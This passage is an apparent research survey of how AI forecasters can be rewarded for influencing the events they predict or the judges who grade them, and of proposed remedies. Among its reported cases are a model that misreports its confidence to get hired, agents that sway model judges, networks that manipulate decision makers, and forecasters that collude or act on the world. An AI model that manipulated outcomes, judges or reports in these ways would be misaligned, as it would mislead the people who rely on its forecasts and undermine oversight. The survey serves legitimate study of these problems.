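Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule solves this problem in general. Under any such rule, a forecaster can sometimes score better by misreporting, even when it gives a separate probability for each action and the forecast doesn't affect any of those probabilities. In some of these cases, the forecast for the chosen action is also wrong. A developer who wants a guarantee against misreporting has to restrict how people use the forecasts or change how they are scored.

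### Which training set-ups reward influence

These results describe a forecaster that chooses the report with the best expected score. Training pushes a model toward such reports only if the rewards depend on how the model's forecasts influence outcomes.

A forecast can't change the outcome in a backtest. Whether the tariffs on India would stay was already settled when the developers sampled forecasts about them, so a report of 0.8 could not have changed the result. Every sampled forecast is scored against the same fixed outcome, and the ordinary proof applies. Live training is equally safe if nobody sees the forecasts, or if they can't affect the event. For example, Han and colleagues ask about the temperature in Dallas in FutureWorld, and no forecast will change that. Their daily benchmark also includes the price of hogs in China, which a widely followed forecast could affect.

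When people react to a public forecast, the training algorithm strongly affects which forecasts a model learns to make. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that some methods treat each outcome as given and adjust the reported number to fit it better, so they tend toward fixed points. Policy-gradient methods instead compare reports by the rewards that followed. Those rewards reflect each report's effects on the world, so these methods tend toward performatively optimal reports.

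GRPO is a policy-gradient method, but the way it groups answers can remove most of this incentive. Han and colleagues sample four forecasts for each question and score all four against the same outcome. In the election example, suppose the model gives forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8 and a website publishes one of them. The table shows the expected penalty for each forecast.

| What happens to the forecasts | Penalty for 0.7 | Penalty for 0.8 |
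|---|---|---|
| Website publishes 0.7, and both share the outcome | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| Website publishes 0.8, and both share the outcome | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| Each is published in a separate, identical election | 0.210 | 0.205 |

When the forecasts share an outcome, 0.7 scores higher than 0.8 whichever one the website publishes. Publishing 0.8 makes the election more predictable, but this improves both scores equally, and GRPO cancels the improvement by subtracting the group's average. As long as the sampled forecasts are fairly close together, the updates move the model's forecast toward the fixed point. Zero-sum scoring, which is designed to counter forecasters' influence on outcomes, relies on the same cancellation.

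The protection disappears when each forecast has its own audience and outcome. For example, an app might tell thousands of students their chances of finishing a course, and a student who hears 90% may try harder than one who hears 60%. If training compares rewards across students, it favors forecasts that make students more predictable, which means discouraging those with a poor chance of finishing.

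Agents that can act have a more direct way to influence events, and training can reward them for it even when all attempts are scored on the same outcome. Suppose an event has an even chance, three attempts forecast 50%, and a fourth forecasts 90%. The fourth has an average advantage of −0.12, so training makes that forecast less likely. But if the fourth attempt also sends emails that raise the event's chance to 90%, its average advantage becomes +0.12, and GRPO reinforces the whole attempt, including the emails. Arun warns that self-fulfilling forecasts may become much harder to deal with if an AI acts in the world between its forecasts.

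A process reward avoids this if the judge finishes grading before the event, because nothing the forecast later causes can raise the grade. MONA relies on the same protection. The judge must also grade the reasoning itself. If the developer instead asks the judge to estimate how well the forecast will score, a competent judge will expect 0.8 to score better than 0.7 in the election example, and will reward the exaggeration in advance.

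A forecaster can also influence the judge, and that does raise its reward. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) compares two web-browsing agents built on GPT-5 mini that differed only in how they were told to write their reasoning. They succeeded about equally often on 50 tasks such as booking and shopping, but two model judges overestimated the success rate of the one told to reason in a confident, manipulative way by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. That agent was following a prompt and had not learned the style through training, but a training reward from either judge would have favored it. Arun describes an imaginary forecasting model, Requiem, to show what this might look like. Its forecasts for the coming weeks, which were rewarded by outcomes, are dry and accurate. Its forecasts for several months ahead have more polished arguments but are less accurate, because an immediate judgment determined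 their reward.

If a judge grades the reasoning after learning the outcome, the forecaster again has an incentive to influence that outcome. Rationales that pointed toward what happened will tend to look wiser to the judge, so a forecaster can gain by making its own prediction come true.

| Training set-up | Does influencing the event pay? | Does influencing the judge pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest scored on outcomes | No | No judge |
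| Live forecasts that nobody sees | No | No judge |
| Published forecasts compared across separate outcomes | Yes | No judge |
| Published forecasts compared on one shared outcome | Very little | No judge |
| Forecasts by agents that can act on the event | Yes | No judge |
| Reasoning graded before the event | No, unless the judge grades the expected score | Yes |
| Reasoning graded after the event | Yes, if the forecast or the agent can affect it | Yes |

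### How a model could come to seek influence

A model might seek influence over events even if its training never rewarded doing so. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways this could happen. The model might choose its forecasts by working out which would score best. Selection between models might favor the ones that influence events. A model trained on past events might learn to seek good scores and keep doing so in situations where it has influence. Finally, developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient updates, and those models might have different incentives.

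Hudson thinks a model that deliberately maximizes its accuracy is both the most likely of these and the most dangerous, according to a post about the work, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*. Such a model would have to predict how people would react to different forecasts and compare the resulting scores. There is some evidence that language models can do something similar. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model its true chance of succeeding at a task. The model then reported high or low confidence to a user, who decided whether to pay it to do the task. If hired, the model earned the fee whether or not it succeeded, but the user might trust it less after a failure.

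The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own chances. It underestimated how readily the user would hire it and bluffed less than it profitably could have. The experiment shows that a current model will misreport a probability it knows when doing so changes a decision in its favor. But the incentive came from the prompt, and the fee did not depend on accuracy. A proper score penalizes the lie itself, so a forecaster rewarded by one has much less to gain from lying.

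Krueger and colleagues tested selection between models in a simple simulation. At each step, a program predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so predicting zero for both was best for that step. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removed all the variation in the first number at the next step, which made it easy to predict. Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent still learned to predict zero. The team then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This often produced programs that made a worse prediction at one step to make the next step easier. In a simulated news feed, recommenders trained this way also changed users' interests sooner, faster and by more.

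Developers apply a similar pressure when they keep the forecaster with the best live record, as do customers when they choose between forecasting companies. This pressure is slight when forecasts have little influence on outcomes. If one forecaster always reported 0.7 in elections like the one above and another always reported 0.8 in separate ones, each would need about 17,000 elections before the expected difference in their average scores reached two standard errors. With an influence of 0.375 and a best report of 1.0, about 1,500 would be enough. Selection is therefore a bigger concern for forecasters with large audiences and many similar questions than for one that forecasts national elections.

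Backtesting does not prevent a model from learning a rule that generalizes badly. "Report your credence" and "report whatever will score best" give identical answers on every question about the past, so training on such questions cannot show which rule a model has learned. In the election example, the first rule leads to 0.7 and the second to 0.8. Hudson, replying to comments on the post, doubts that training only on events a forecast cannot affect can produce the right incentives for events that it can. This possibility is the most relevant one for existing forecasters, since developers trained nearly all of them on backtests, but no experiment discussed here tests it with a language model.

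Hudson showed that small neural networks learn to manipulate decisions when training rewards it directly. The networks predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision maker usually chose the actions with the best predicted results. Training rewarded the networks both for accuracy and for the effect of their predictions on that choice. They became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving early. When Hudson stopped rewarding the effect on the choice in a network that had already learned to manipulate, further training removed only part of the behavior.

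Nobody has yet reported a similar experiment with a language model whose published forecasts affect real events. The effect could be hard to recognize. If a forecaster reported 80% for many elections where the actual chance was 72.5%, about 140 results would reveal the gap, but it would look like ordinary overconfidence. A developer could test for this by asking the same model for forecasts that it believes nobody will read. If those were well calibrated but its public forecasts on similar questions were not, that would suggest the model was taking its influence into account.

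## Ways to remove the incentive to influence outcomes

People use forecasts to decide how to act, so a developer often can't keep a forecast from affecting events, but can try to keep that effect from earning reward. Changing the scoring formula only partly achieves this. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a class of scores that avoids manipulation in one simple model of yes-or-no forecasts, but with three or more outcomes no proper score avoids it in general. Most proposals therefore keep an ordinary score and change how the developer uses it.

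### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle. ("Oracle" is their word for an AI that only answers questions.) Whenever someone asks it a question, a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people do see it, and the forecaster gets no reward. Occasionally the system hides the answer, which they call an erasure, then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden forecast automatically. If I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward for reporting p when the outcome is y is

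R = I × S(p, y),

where S is any strictly proper score. Only forecasts that no reader could react to earn anything, so the usual proof applies again. The best report is the event's probability given that nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram with two versions of the world. The reward depends only on the version where the answer goes unread, so changing the real one gains the forecaster nothing.

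The oracle's answer is honest, but readers may mistake it for the chance after the forecast is published. In the earlier election example, publishing a forecast of p made the leading candidate's chance of winning 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7). If that chance would be 60% without a published forecast, the oracle reports 60%, and publishing the report raises the chance to 67.5%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its public forecasts were still too low, each by 30% of what the company would have earned without a public forecast.

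People deciding whether to take precautions often need the undisturbed probability, which is how likely the danger is if they take none. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that warnings about future risks should lead people to prevent the predicted harm, and a counterfactual oracle loses no reward when that happens.

The main drawback of scoring only hidden forecasts is that it yields little training data. If the system hides one forecast in a hundred, it needs about 700,000 questions to collect 7,076 scored forecasts, the number of training questions Turtel and colleagues used. Hiding more forecasts speeds up learning but leaves more people without an answer. Someone must also take whatever action the question assumes. For example, a forecast of whether a treatment will work can be rewarded only if doctors test the treatment without having seen the forecast.

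Backtests require far fewer resources but, as explained earlier, they can't show how a model will behave once its forecasts have influence. With random erasure, the forecaster can't tell when it answers whether its forecast will be hidden or made public, so training covers the same questions on which its forecasts could have influence.

An erased forecast must also not be replaced by another. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then forecast the effects of the second's answer. This is hard to ensure now that many AI systems forecast the same tournament questions. A company may also sell one model's forecasts to thousands of customers, and hiding the answer from one customer does not show what would happen if none of them had it.

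*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a system that erases answers only in the imagined world it uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. The system works out which answer would be most accurate if nobody read it. This requires a model of the world that a developer can edit so that nobody reads the answer, and a language model has no obvious part that could be edited in this way.

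Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggested limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. A forecaster that publishes a single probability is close to this, while a long rationale offers more ways to sway readers. But even a short answer can make itself true. If the oracle names the stock that will do best next week, investors may buy it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended this design for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

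### Treating the event's probability as fixed

A developer can also let people read every forecast but ignore the forecast's influence when updating the model. Suppose a report of p leads to an actual probability of f(p). As the report rises, the expected Brier penalty changes at a rate of

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The term 2(p − f(p)) corrects errors. The term f′(p)(1 − 2p) comes from the forecast's effect on the event and creates the incentive to exaggerate. At the honest report of 70% in the election example, the error term is zero and the influence term is −0.1, so raising the report lowers the penalty. A training method that drops the influence term stops only at a fixed point, where p = f(p).

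Oesterheld and colleagues describe several procedures that remove the incentive to influence outcomes. The procedures are designed to produce performatively stable forecasts. A forecast is performatively stable if no other report would score better against the probabilities that the forecast itself produced. Under a strictly proper score, these forecasts are exactly the fixed points, meaning the forecasts that match the probabilities they produce.

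One such procedure is repeated retraining, in which the developer publishes a forecast, sees how often the event happens, fits the model to those results and publishes again. If the first forecast in the election example is 20%, the next three are 57.5%, 66.9% and 69.2%. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining error. But these figures hold only if the developer can measure the event's probability exactly. Even with results from 100 similar elections, the estimate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the method suits an app with thousands of students better than a national election.

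Retraining converges to a single fixed point if moving the forecast by 10 points always moves the event's probability by less than 10. Otherwise it may never settle. Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. At a forecast of 90%, they get the care, so retraining lowers the forecast to 20%. The hospital then withdraws the care, and the risk returns to 90%. A forecaster that maximized its Brier score would be even worse for these patients. It would report exactly 70%, just low enough that the hospital withholds the care, and nine in ten of them would die.

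When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one retraining reaches. In the bank-run example, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a newspaper forecast that starts at 55% falls to about 11% after 14 rounds, while one that starts at 65% climbs toward 90%. The procedure does not favor the more predictable result, but an arbitrary first guess can still make a run nine times as likely.

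Good calibration would not reveal the harm done by self-fulfilling forecasts, because the outcomes would still match the forecasts. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* notes that seemingly accurate forecasts of a high risk of unemployment can be self-fulfilling. The people concerned might have found work without the forecast.

### Regret and small traders

Judging a live forecaster by its regret can also remove the reward for influence. Regret is the score the best possible forecast would have earned on the same outcomes, minus the score the forecaster earned. Under the Brier score, average regret is (p − f(p))². In the election example, a report of 80% has a lower expected penalty than the honest report of 70%, but its average regret is 0.0056 rather than zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under some conditions on the scores and on f, that a forecaster's average regret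 shrinks to zero exactly when its average error does.

The comparison has to use the outcomes that actually happened. If the developer instead scores each alternative forecast on the outcomes it would have caused, the 80% forecast scores best again. The incentive also returns if the developer trains several models to avoid regret and then keeps the one with the best live score.

Regret is hard to measure, because nobody observes f(p) directly. A prediction market gets a similar result without measuring it. In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues analyze, each trader submits a probability, and the market publishes an average weighted by the traders' capital. A trader with little capital barely moves the published forecast, so its score depends almost entirely on its own accuracy. For the Brier score on yes-or-no questions, the trader's error is at most

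½ × (its share of the capital) × (the influence of the market's forecast).

In the election example, a single trader would report 80%. The market forecast would be 74% with two equal traders, 70.7% with ten and 70.1% with a hundred. But if one trader holds most of the capital, the published forecast can be wrong even though the small traders' forecasts are accurate. A hundred copies of one model that share their rewards would behave like a single large trader. A market of small traders may also settle on a harmful fixed point, as retraining may.

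### Forecasting each option separately

A decision maker can avoid depending on a fixed point by asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. The hospital, for example, would ask for a patient's risk with extra care and without it. A forecast for one response can't change that response, but the forecasts can still influence the outcome by affecting which response the decision maker chooses.

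In the earlier example from Othman and Sandholm, a forecaster exploits this by understating the better option's chance of success. Plan A succeeds 50% of the time, plan B succeeds 25% of the time, and a company picks the plan with the higher forecast. Under the log score, which Hudson uses for this example, reporting 20% for plan A instead of 50% makes the company pick plan B and raises the forecaster's expected score from −0.693 to −0.562. The same incentive could be fatal in the hospital example. A 90% risk of death is easier to predict than a 20% risk, so the forecaster scores best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%.

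A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so it pays as much for correctly forecasting a failure as for correctly forecasting a success. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no such score can remove the incentive to influence outcomes for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that an asymmetric reward can work if the decision maker lets the forecaster choose the option and pays the forecaster according to how good the result is. But the decision maker must then state how much every possible result is worth, and the forecaster has a reason to influence that valuation.

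Chen and colleagues found another remedy in 2011, which is to choose partly at random. The company gives each plan some chance of being picked, then divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the plan it picked. If it picks plan a with probability π(a), the expected reward is

Σ π(a) × S(a)/π(a) = Σ S(a),

where S(a) is the expected score of the forecast for plan a. The probabilities cancel, so changing the company's choice gains the forecaster nothing. Reporting 20% for plan A now costs it 0.223, because that forecast counts in full.

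The drawback is that the company must sometimes pick the worse plan. If it picks plan B 1% of the time, its chance of success falls by only a quarter of a percentage point. But if the hospital withheld extra care from 1% of the patients in the example, about seven more people in every thousand would die. Hudson doubts that people would keep a promise to take a terrible option just because a random draw selected it. The training signal also gets noisier, because the score for a plan with a 1% chance of being picked is multiplied by 100 when the company picks it.

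### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own proposal needs no random choices. Two or more forecasters each report probabilities for every option, and the decision maker scores them against each other on the option it takes. With n forecasters, forecaster i earns

Rᵢ = Sᵢ − (sum of the other forecasters' scores)/(n − 1).

When several forecasters compete for rewards that always add up to zero, they gain nothing by leading the decision maker to an option that is easier to predict, because all their scores rise together and the increases cancel out. They also gain nothing by making the world harder to predict. A forecaster can still gain by being more accurate than the others, and it can't control what they report, so it does best by being honest about the option the decision maker takes.

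The decision maker also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision maker judges each option by its most favorable forecast. The table applies this rule to plans A and B with two forecasters, X and Y, who both know the true probabilities.

| Reports | Plan chosen | X's log score | Y's log score | X's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
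| X says 20% for plan A | A | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| X says 60% for plan B | B | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |
| Both say 20% for plan A | B | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |

When both forecasters understate plan A, neither loses anything, but either could gain 0.223 by going back to reporting 50%, which would lead the company to choose plan A. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports where neither forecaster would gain by changing only its own, the decision maker takes the best option and both forecasters are honest about it. Among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

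The forecasts for rejected options can still be wrong, but not wildly, because a rival could gain by exposing a large error. Hudson also analyzes a rule of always choosing an option on which the forecasters disagree, which makes honesty about every option strictly best. But under that rule, a slight error in one forecast could lead the decision maker to choose a terrible option.

Vague options leave a forecaster room to influence outcomes. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecaster can still affect what they order there. A long list of precise options would reduce this problem. The decision maker can split the list in half, ask how things would turn out if it chose from each half, and repeat with the better half. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

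Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on the kind of small neural networks described earlier, which learned to manipulate a simulated decision maker when training rewarded them for influencing it. Each network competed with either a frozen copy of itself or a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the network. In both setups, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action and about all the possible actions together. The decision maker's results also kept improving after those under ordinary training had levelled off.

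Another experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Making each network compete with an identical copy removed about as much of the manipulation as no longer rewarding influence did. Competition between slightly different versions removed more of it, did so faster, and gave the decision maker better results. Its advantage over no longer rewarding influence was statistically significant, but its advantage over competition between identical copies was not. Hudson suggests that when the two versions disagree about an action, the more accurate one gains if the decision maker takes that action, so neglected actions get tested.

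These networks could only output probabilities, and their simulated world was very simple. But applying the idea to a language model might not require a new algorithm. If GRPO subtracts a group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and all n answers share one decision and one outcome, each answer's advantage is (n − 1)/n times Hudson's reward.

### Unequal knowledge and collusion

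Hudson's proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Suppose Y knows nothing and reports 50% for everything, while the company averages the two forecasts. Y's log score is then −0.693 whichever plan the company chooses. If X is honest, the company picks plan A and X earns nothing. If X reports 20% for plan A, the averages are 35% for plan A and 37.5% for plan B. The company picks plan B, and X earns 0.131. Y's score no longer cancels X's gain, so X again has an incentive to manipulate the company's choice.

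Using copies of one model would make the forecasters' knowledge more equal. But copies that expect to give identical answers expect to earn zero whatever they report, so they have no incentive to be honest. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* suggests that each copy should treat the other's forecast as outside its control, and calls ensuring this an open problem. Two forecasters could also agree on a false report because they both wanted the same decision. Either could raise its score by breaking the agreement, but would do so only if it cared more about its score than about the decision.

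Competition could even encourage forecasters that can act to interfere with outcomes. A commenter on Hudson's post imagined a forecaster that bribes the leading presidential candidate to drop out, then predicts a win for the opponent while its rivals still favor the leader. Hudson accepted the point and replied that, by default, predictive models can only make predictions. That is not true of a forecasting agent with access to email or money.

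Zero-sum scoring also works for an ordinary published forecast, but less well. If the forecasters know in advance whose forecast the newspaper will publish, and the others see it before making their own, then in equilibrium they all report the same fixed point and none gains from choosing one fixed point over another. Hudson warns that the outcome could still be disastrous, since the scoring gives forecasters no reason to avoid the 90% forecast in the bank-run example.

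### Asking about a world without the forecast

A developer might instead leave training unchanged and write a prompt that describes a world in which nobody published the forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this kind of approach. The paper treats a language model as a predictor of what observers of the world would record, so a prompt serves as evidence that someone observed certain text. The model infers what kind of world would have produced that text and predicts what else would appear there.

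Careful prompting needs no hidden forecasts or rival models, but it assumes that the model is already safe in an important respect. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a predictor that makes each output as accurate as it can and never chooses one output to make later ones easier to predict. Careful prompting gives such a predictor a better question to answer. If a model has learned in training to influence outcomes, prompting does not remove that tendency.

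A prompt also gives a model observations without establishing the facts behind them. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a developer can tell the model that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but the model may infer that a thief put a picture in front of the camera. Similarly, a statement that nobody published a forecast might lead the model to treat the text as fiction. In 2023, the team found signs that a GPT-3.5 model did this with text about the future. It often labeled newspaper excerpts dated after 2022 as fake but accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The team suggested training on text in date order or labeling it with dates and sources. Forecasting models that learn from dated articles and later outcomes are already trained in a similar way.

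The less likely the described world is, the stranger the model's explanation for it may be. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of a model told that Hubinger had moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model might infer that he had gone home to his family. With the information that he grew up there, it might infer that there had been an earthquake. A missing forecast can lead to a similar error. If a newspaper usually publishes forecasts only for troubled banks, a model told that it published none for a certain bank may infer that the bank was sound. The random draw in a counterfactual oracle avoids this error because it hides forecasts regardless of the bank's condition.

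## Questions that resolve too late to train on

A question that won't resolve until 2050 has no outcome to score yet, so hiding forecasts or making forecasters compete does not help. Supporters of process rewards consider such questions their strongest case, since a judge can grade the reasoning today. According to *OracleProto* (2026), the developers of the forecasting system Echo already describe training it with process-based rewards on unresolved events. But immediate grades may teach a model to write impressive rather than accurate forecasts of the distant future.

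### Accurate at one month, persuasive at three

Arun illustrates the problem with Requiem, the imaginary model mentioned earlier, whose long-range forecasts are more polished than its short-range ones but less accurate. In August 2032, when its one-month forecasts beat the best human forecasters', its developers ask who will win the November presidential election. Requiem gives an argument for its forecast, but events over the following weeks don't go as the argument suggested, even on intermediate questions that Requiem should have been able to forecast. In training, its developers had used outcomes to reward only the forecasts that resolved within about a month, and a reward model had graded the rest immediately.

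In this story, Requiem was largely capable of good three-month forecasts, but training had never rewarded it for making them. Developers who suspected this could check before the events resolved. Honest forecasts change as news arrives, but on average they don't move in a predictable direction. Suppose Requiem's three-month forecasts for a large set of events average 70%, and its forecasts for the same events two months later average 60%. If the later forecasts are well calibrated, the earlier ones were too high.

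### Rewarding a forecast with the next one

Arun describes a proposal called recursive forecasting, which replaces one long forecast with a chain of short ones. On August 7, the developer asks Requiem to predict the election forecast it will give on September 7. On September 7, Requiem predicts its October 7 forecast, and on October 7 it predicts the election result. The developer rewards each forecast a month after it is made, scoring the first two against the forecast that follows and the last against the result.

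Suppose that in August the candidate has a 60% chance of winning, and that news in each of the next two months is equally likely to raise or lower that chance by 10 percentage points. The table shows the Brier penalties if the news is good both times and the candidate wins.

| Date | What the model predicts | Report | Later value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Its September report | 60% | 70% | 0.01 |
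| September 7 | Its October report | 70% | 80% | 0.01 |
| October 7 | The election | 80% | 100% (a win) | 0.04 |

In August, the model expects its September report to be either 50% or 70%. It minimizes its average squared penalty by reporting the mean, 60%, which is also the candidate's chance of winning. The two match because an honest forecaster's current credence is the average of the credences it expects to hold later.

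The next forecast is also a much less noisy target than the election result. As of August, the result has a variance of 0.24, while the September report has a variance of 0.01. By the earlier formula for comparing two forecasters, detecting a 10-point error would take 384 elections if forecasts were scored on the results, but only 16 if they were scored on the next report.

This advantage depends on the later reports being honest, which the early links can't ensure. A model that reported 90% on all three dates would be penalized only for the last report, which is scored against the election. The case for honesty therefore works backward from the election result. The October report should be honest because that result determines its reward. The best September report is then an honest prediction of the October report, and the same reasoning applies to August. For a question about 2050 with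 yearly links, the model would start earning rewards in 2027, but no outcome would correct its reports for decades.

The model must also treat each reward separately. Suppose it reported 70% in September and its October estimate is 80%. If it also optimized for its September reward, its best October report would be 75%, which cuts the avoidable penalty from 0.01 to 0.005. Its forecasts would then respond too slowly to news. The method is meant for models that optimize only for rewards they will receive soon, and Arun is unsure how serious the risk is that a model would cooperate with its later selves.

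### The link to temporal difference learning

Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that updates an estimate using a later estimate. If V is the estimated value of a situation, the update from August to September is

V(August) ← V(August) + α[r + γV(September) − V(August)].

Here α sets the size of the update, r is any reward received between the two estimates, and γ discounts later rewards. In the election example, r is 0 because nothing has resolved, and γ is 1 because later rewards aren't discounted. With α = 0.1, a rise from 60% to 70% moves the model's estimate for situations like August's from 60% to 61%. The usual form of the method adjusts only the earlier estimate, so it doesn't train the model to keep its later estimate close to the earlier one.

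Arun mainly wants honest answers from a model that can already forecast well. The developer explains the rewards to the model, which might then forecast honestly even before any training. If the model is not yet a good forecaster, training it on the chain should improve its forecasts, as in ordinary temporal difference learning.

Ye and colleagues score all of AlphaBet's forecasts against the final outcome. This avoids training on a later forecast's mistakes, but they cannot reward any forecast until the event resolves.

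### How a shared bias grows

Suppose the model is biased toward optimistic answers and always reports 5 points more than the number that would score best. If the candidate's chance is 60%, the model's October report averages 65%. The best-scoring number in September is then 65%, so the model reports 70%, and in August it reports 75%. Twelve monthly links would turn a 30% chance into a report of 90%.

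Arun notes that such a preference compounds linearly under the Brier score but exponentially under the log score. Under the log score, the preference can multiply the reported probability of an unlikely event by a nearly constant factor at each link. If that factor starts at 1.25, a 1% chance becomes about 8% after ten links.

Training can correct this, because at every link the model predicts a higher number than it later gives. In the election example, detecting a 5-point bias in the August report would take about 64 questions. Detecting the same bias in the October report would take about 1,400, because that report has to be compared with election results.

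Other errors don't grow with the length of the chain. If the model overrates incumbents by 15 points, its earlier reports correctly predict an October report that is 15 points too high. The error enters only once, but none of the intermediate rewards reveals it.

### What recursive forecasting requires

The final measurement has to be trustworthy. In Arun's example, a model asked whether AIs will take control from people might expect those AIs to control its later rewards, and so give whatever answer they would reward. Arun therefore recommends rewarding forecasts this way mainly for events that will resolve well before developers could lose control of the rewards. Measurements can also mislead without any takeover. A developer might ask which method of auditing AI systems will work best, and measure success on test models built to have hidden faults. The best-scoring answer would then be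 the method that works best on the test models, even if it misses real faults.

The model also has to expect the developer to deliver the rewards. If it treats the exercise as only an evaluation, it may go back to writing whatever it predicts a grader will rate highly. It would help if the developer had a record of keeping such promises. The forecast should have little influence on the event, because a chain rewards self-fulfilling forecasts just as direct scoring does. Developers also should not train another model to obtain favorable forecasts, because that model could learn to tamper with the measurements.

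The post reports no test of the method. A comment on *higher order forecasts*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, also suggested a chain, with yearly links for questions about 2050. A reply pointed out that ordinary prediction markets should already work this way, since a trader who expects the price to rise next week can buy now and sell then.

### Market prices as a reward

A market price is available long before the event resolves. If the price is the training target, a model scores best by reporting that price, just as it would by reporting a judge's probability if that were the target. The developer avoids the noise of single outcomes but accepts the market's errors, which Xu and colleagues describe as exchanging variance for bias.

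*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) found that probabilities were a better training target than single outcomes. The thesis first tested this on grade-school math problems with answers between 25 and 75, using three copies of a small model. The first copy earned more reward the closer it came to the right answer. The second was trained on random outcomes, so if the right answer was 70, its target had a 70% chance of being 100 and a 30% chance of being 0. The third was rewarded only for using the right format. After 512 examples, the copy trained on exact answers was right about 75% of the time. The copy trained on random outcomes averaged 65%, slightly below the 67.5% of the copy rewarded only for format.

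The thesis used standard GRPO, which pushes the model toward extreme answers. This may explain why training on random outcomes did worse than training on format alone. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says this weakens the thesis's outcome-based results. The test also gave the model exact probabilities, which no market can provide.

Levy then trained models on the prices of Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded questions, with a short news summary for each. Each forecast received the log score averaged over Yes and No, weighted by the market's probabilities. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from −1.66 to −0.42, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at −0.62. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters did not do detectably better than the smallest, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. The ceiling on the score may also have contributed, since a forecast that exactly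 matches a 10% market price scores only −0.33. These scores measure agreement with the market, so they don't show that the small model was better than Claude at predicting events.

Models trained on resolved questions ended up answering 50% every time. Levy attributes this to the noise in single outcomes, but these models also had different questions and had to find their own evidence in old versions of Wikipedia. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reward.

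The same developer later switched to resolved outcomes while building the simulated internet described earlier. Training on prices had quickly improved the model's forecasts on heavily traded questions, but the improvement generalized poorly to other kinds. The developer suspects that popular questions attract so much online commentary that the model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of doing its own reasoning.

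This is a serious problem for distant questions, which often have no active market. Even where one exists, its price may be a poor guide to the probability. Suppose an event in 2050 has a 90% chance, the market pays no interest, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A share that pays a dollar in 24 years if the event happens is worth about 35 cents to them, and the opposite share is worth about 4 cents. Traders would have no reason to buy either share while the first is priced between 35 and 96 cents, so a badly wrong price could persist.

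### Later prices and later forecasts

Lee and colleagues suggest using a later market price to reward an earlier forecast. Suppose a spacecraft has an even chance of passing its first test, and its launch then succeeds 80% of the time after a pass and 20% after a failure, so the chance of a successful launch today is 50%. The launch result has a variance of 0.25, but an accurate price set after the test has a variance of only 0.09. Today's price avoids this noise, but it may contain errors about both the test and the launch, while the later price no longer depends on guesses about the test.

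Where no market exists, Lee and colleagues propose training the model on its own later forecast, which can draw on news that its present forecast could not. This would allow training on questions with no clear resolution criteria, such as whether Covid vaccines will be effective. But each forecast is then scored against a later one, with no final outcome to end the chain, so the model scores best by predicting its later forecast, including any mistakes in it.

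### Scoring forecasters against each other

A forecast can also be scored against other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes putting forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Forecasters do best by reporting the median they expect, which should be close to their honest estimate if they expect the other team to be careful and well informed.

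Forecasters can also agree in many other ways. In the paper's example, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number, so they could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If they know that one of them always works hard, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, the careful answer is the only stable choice.

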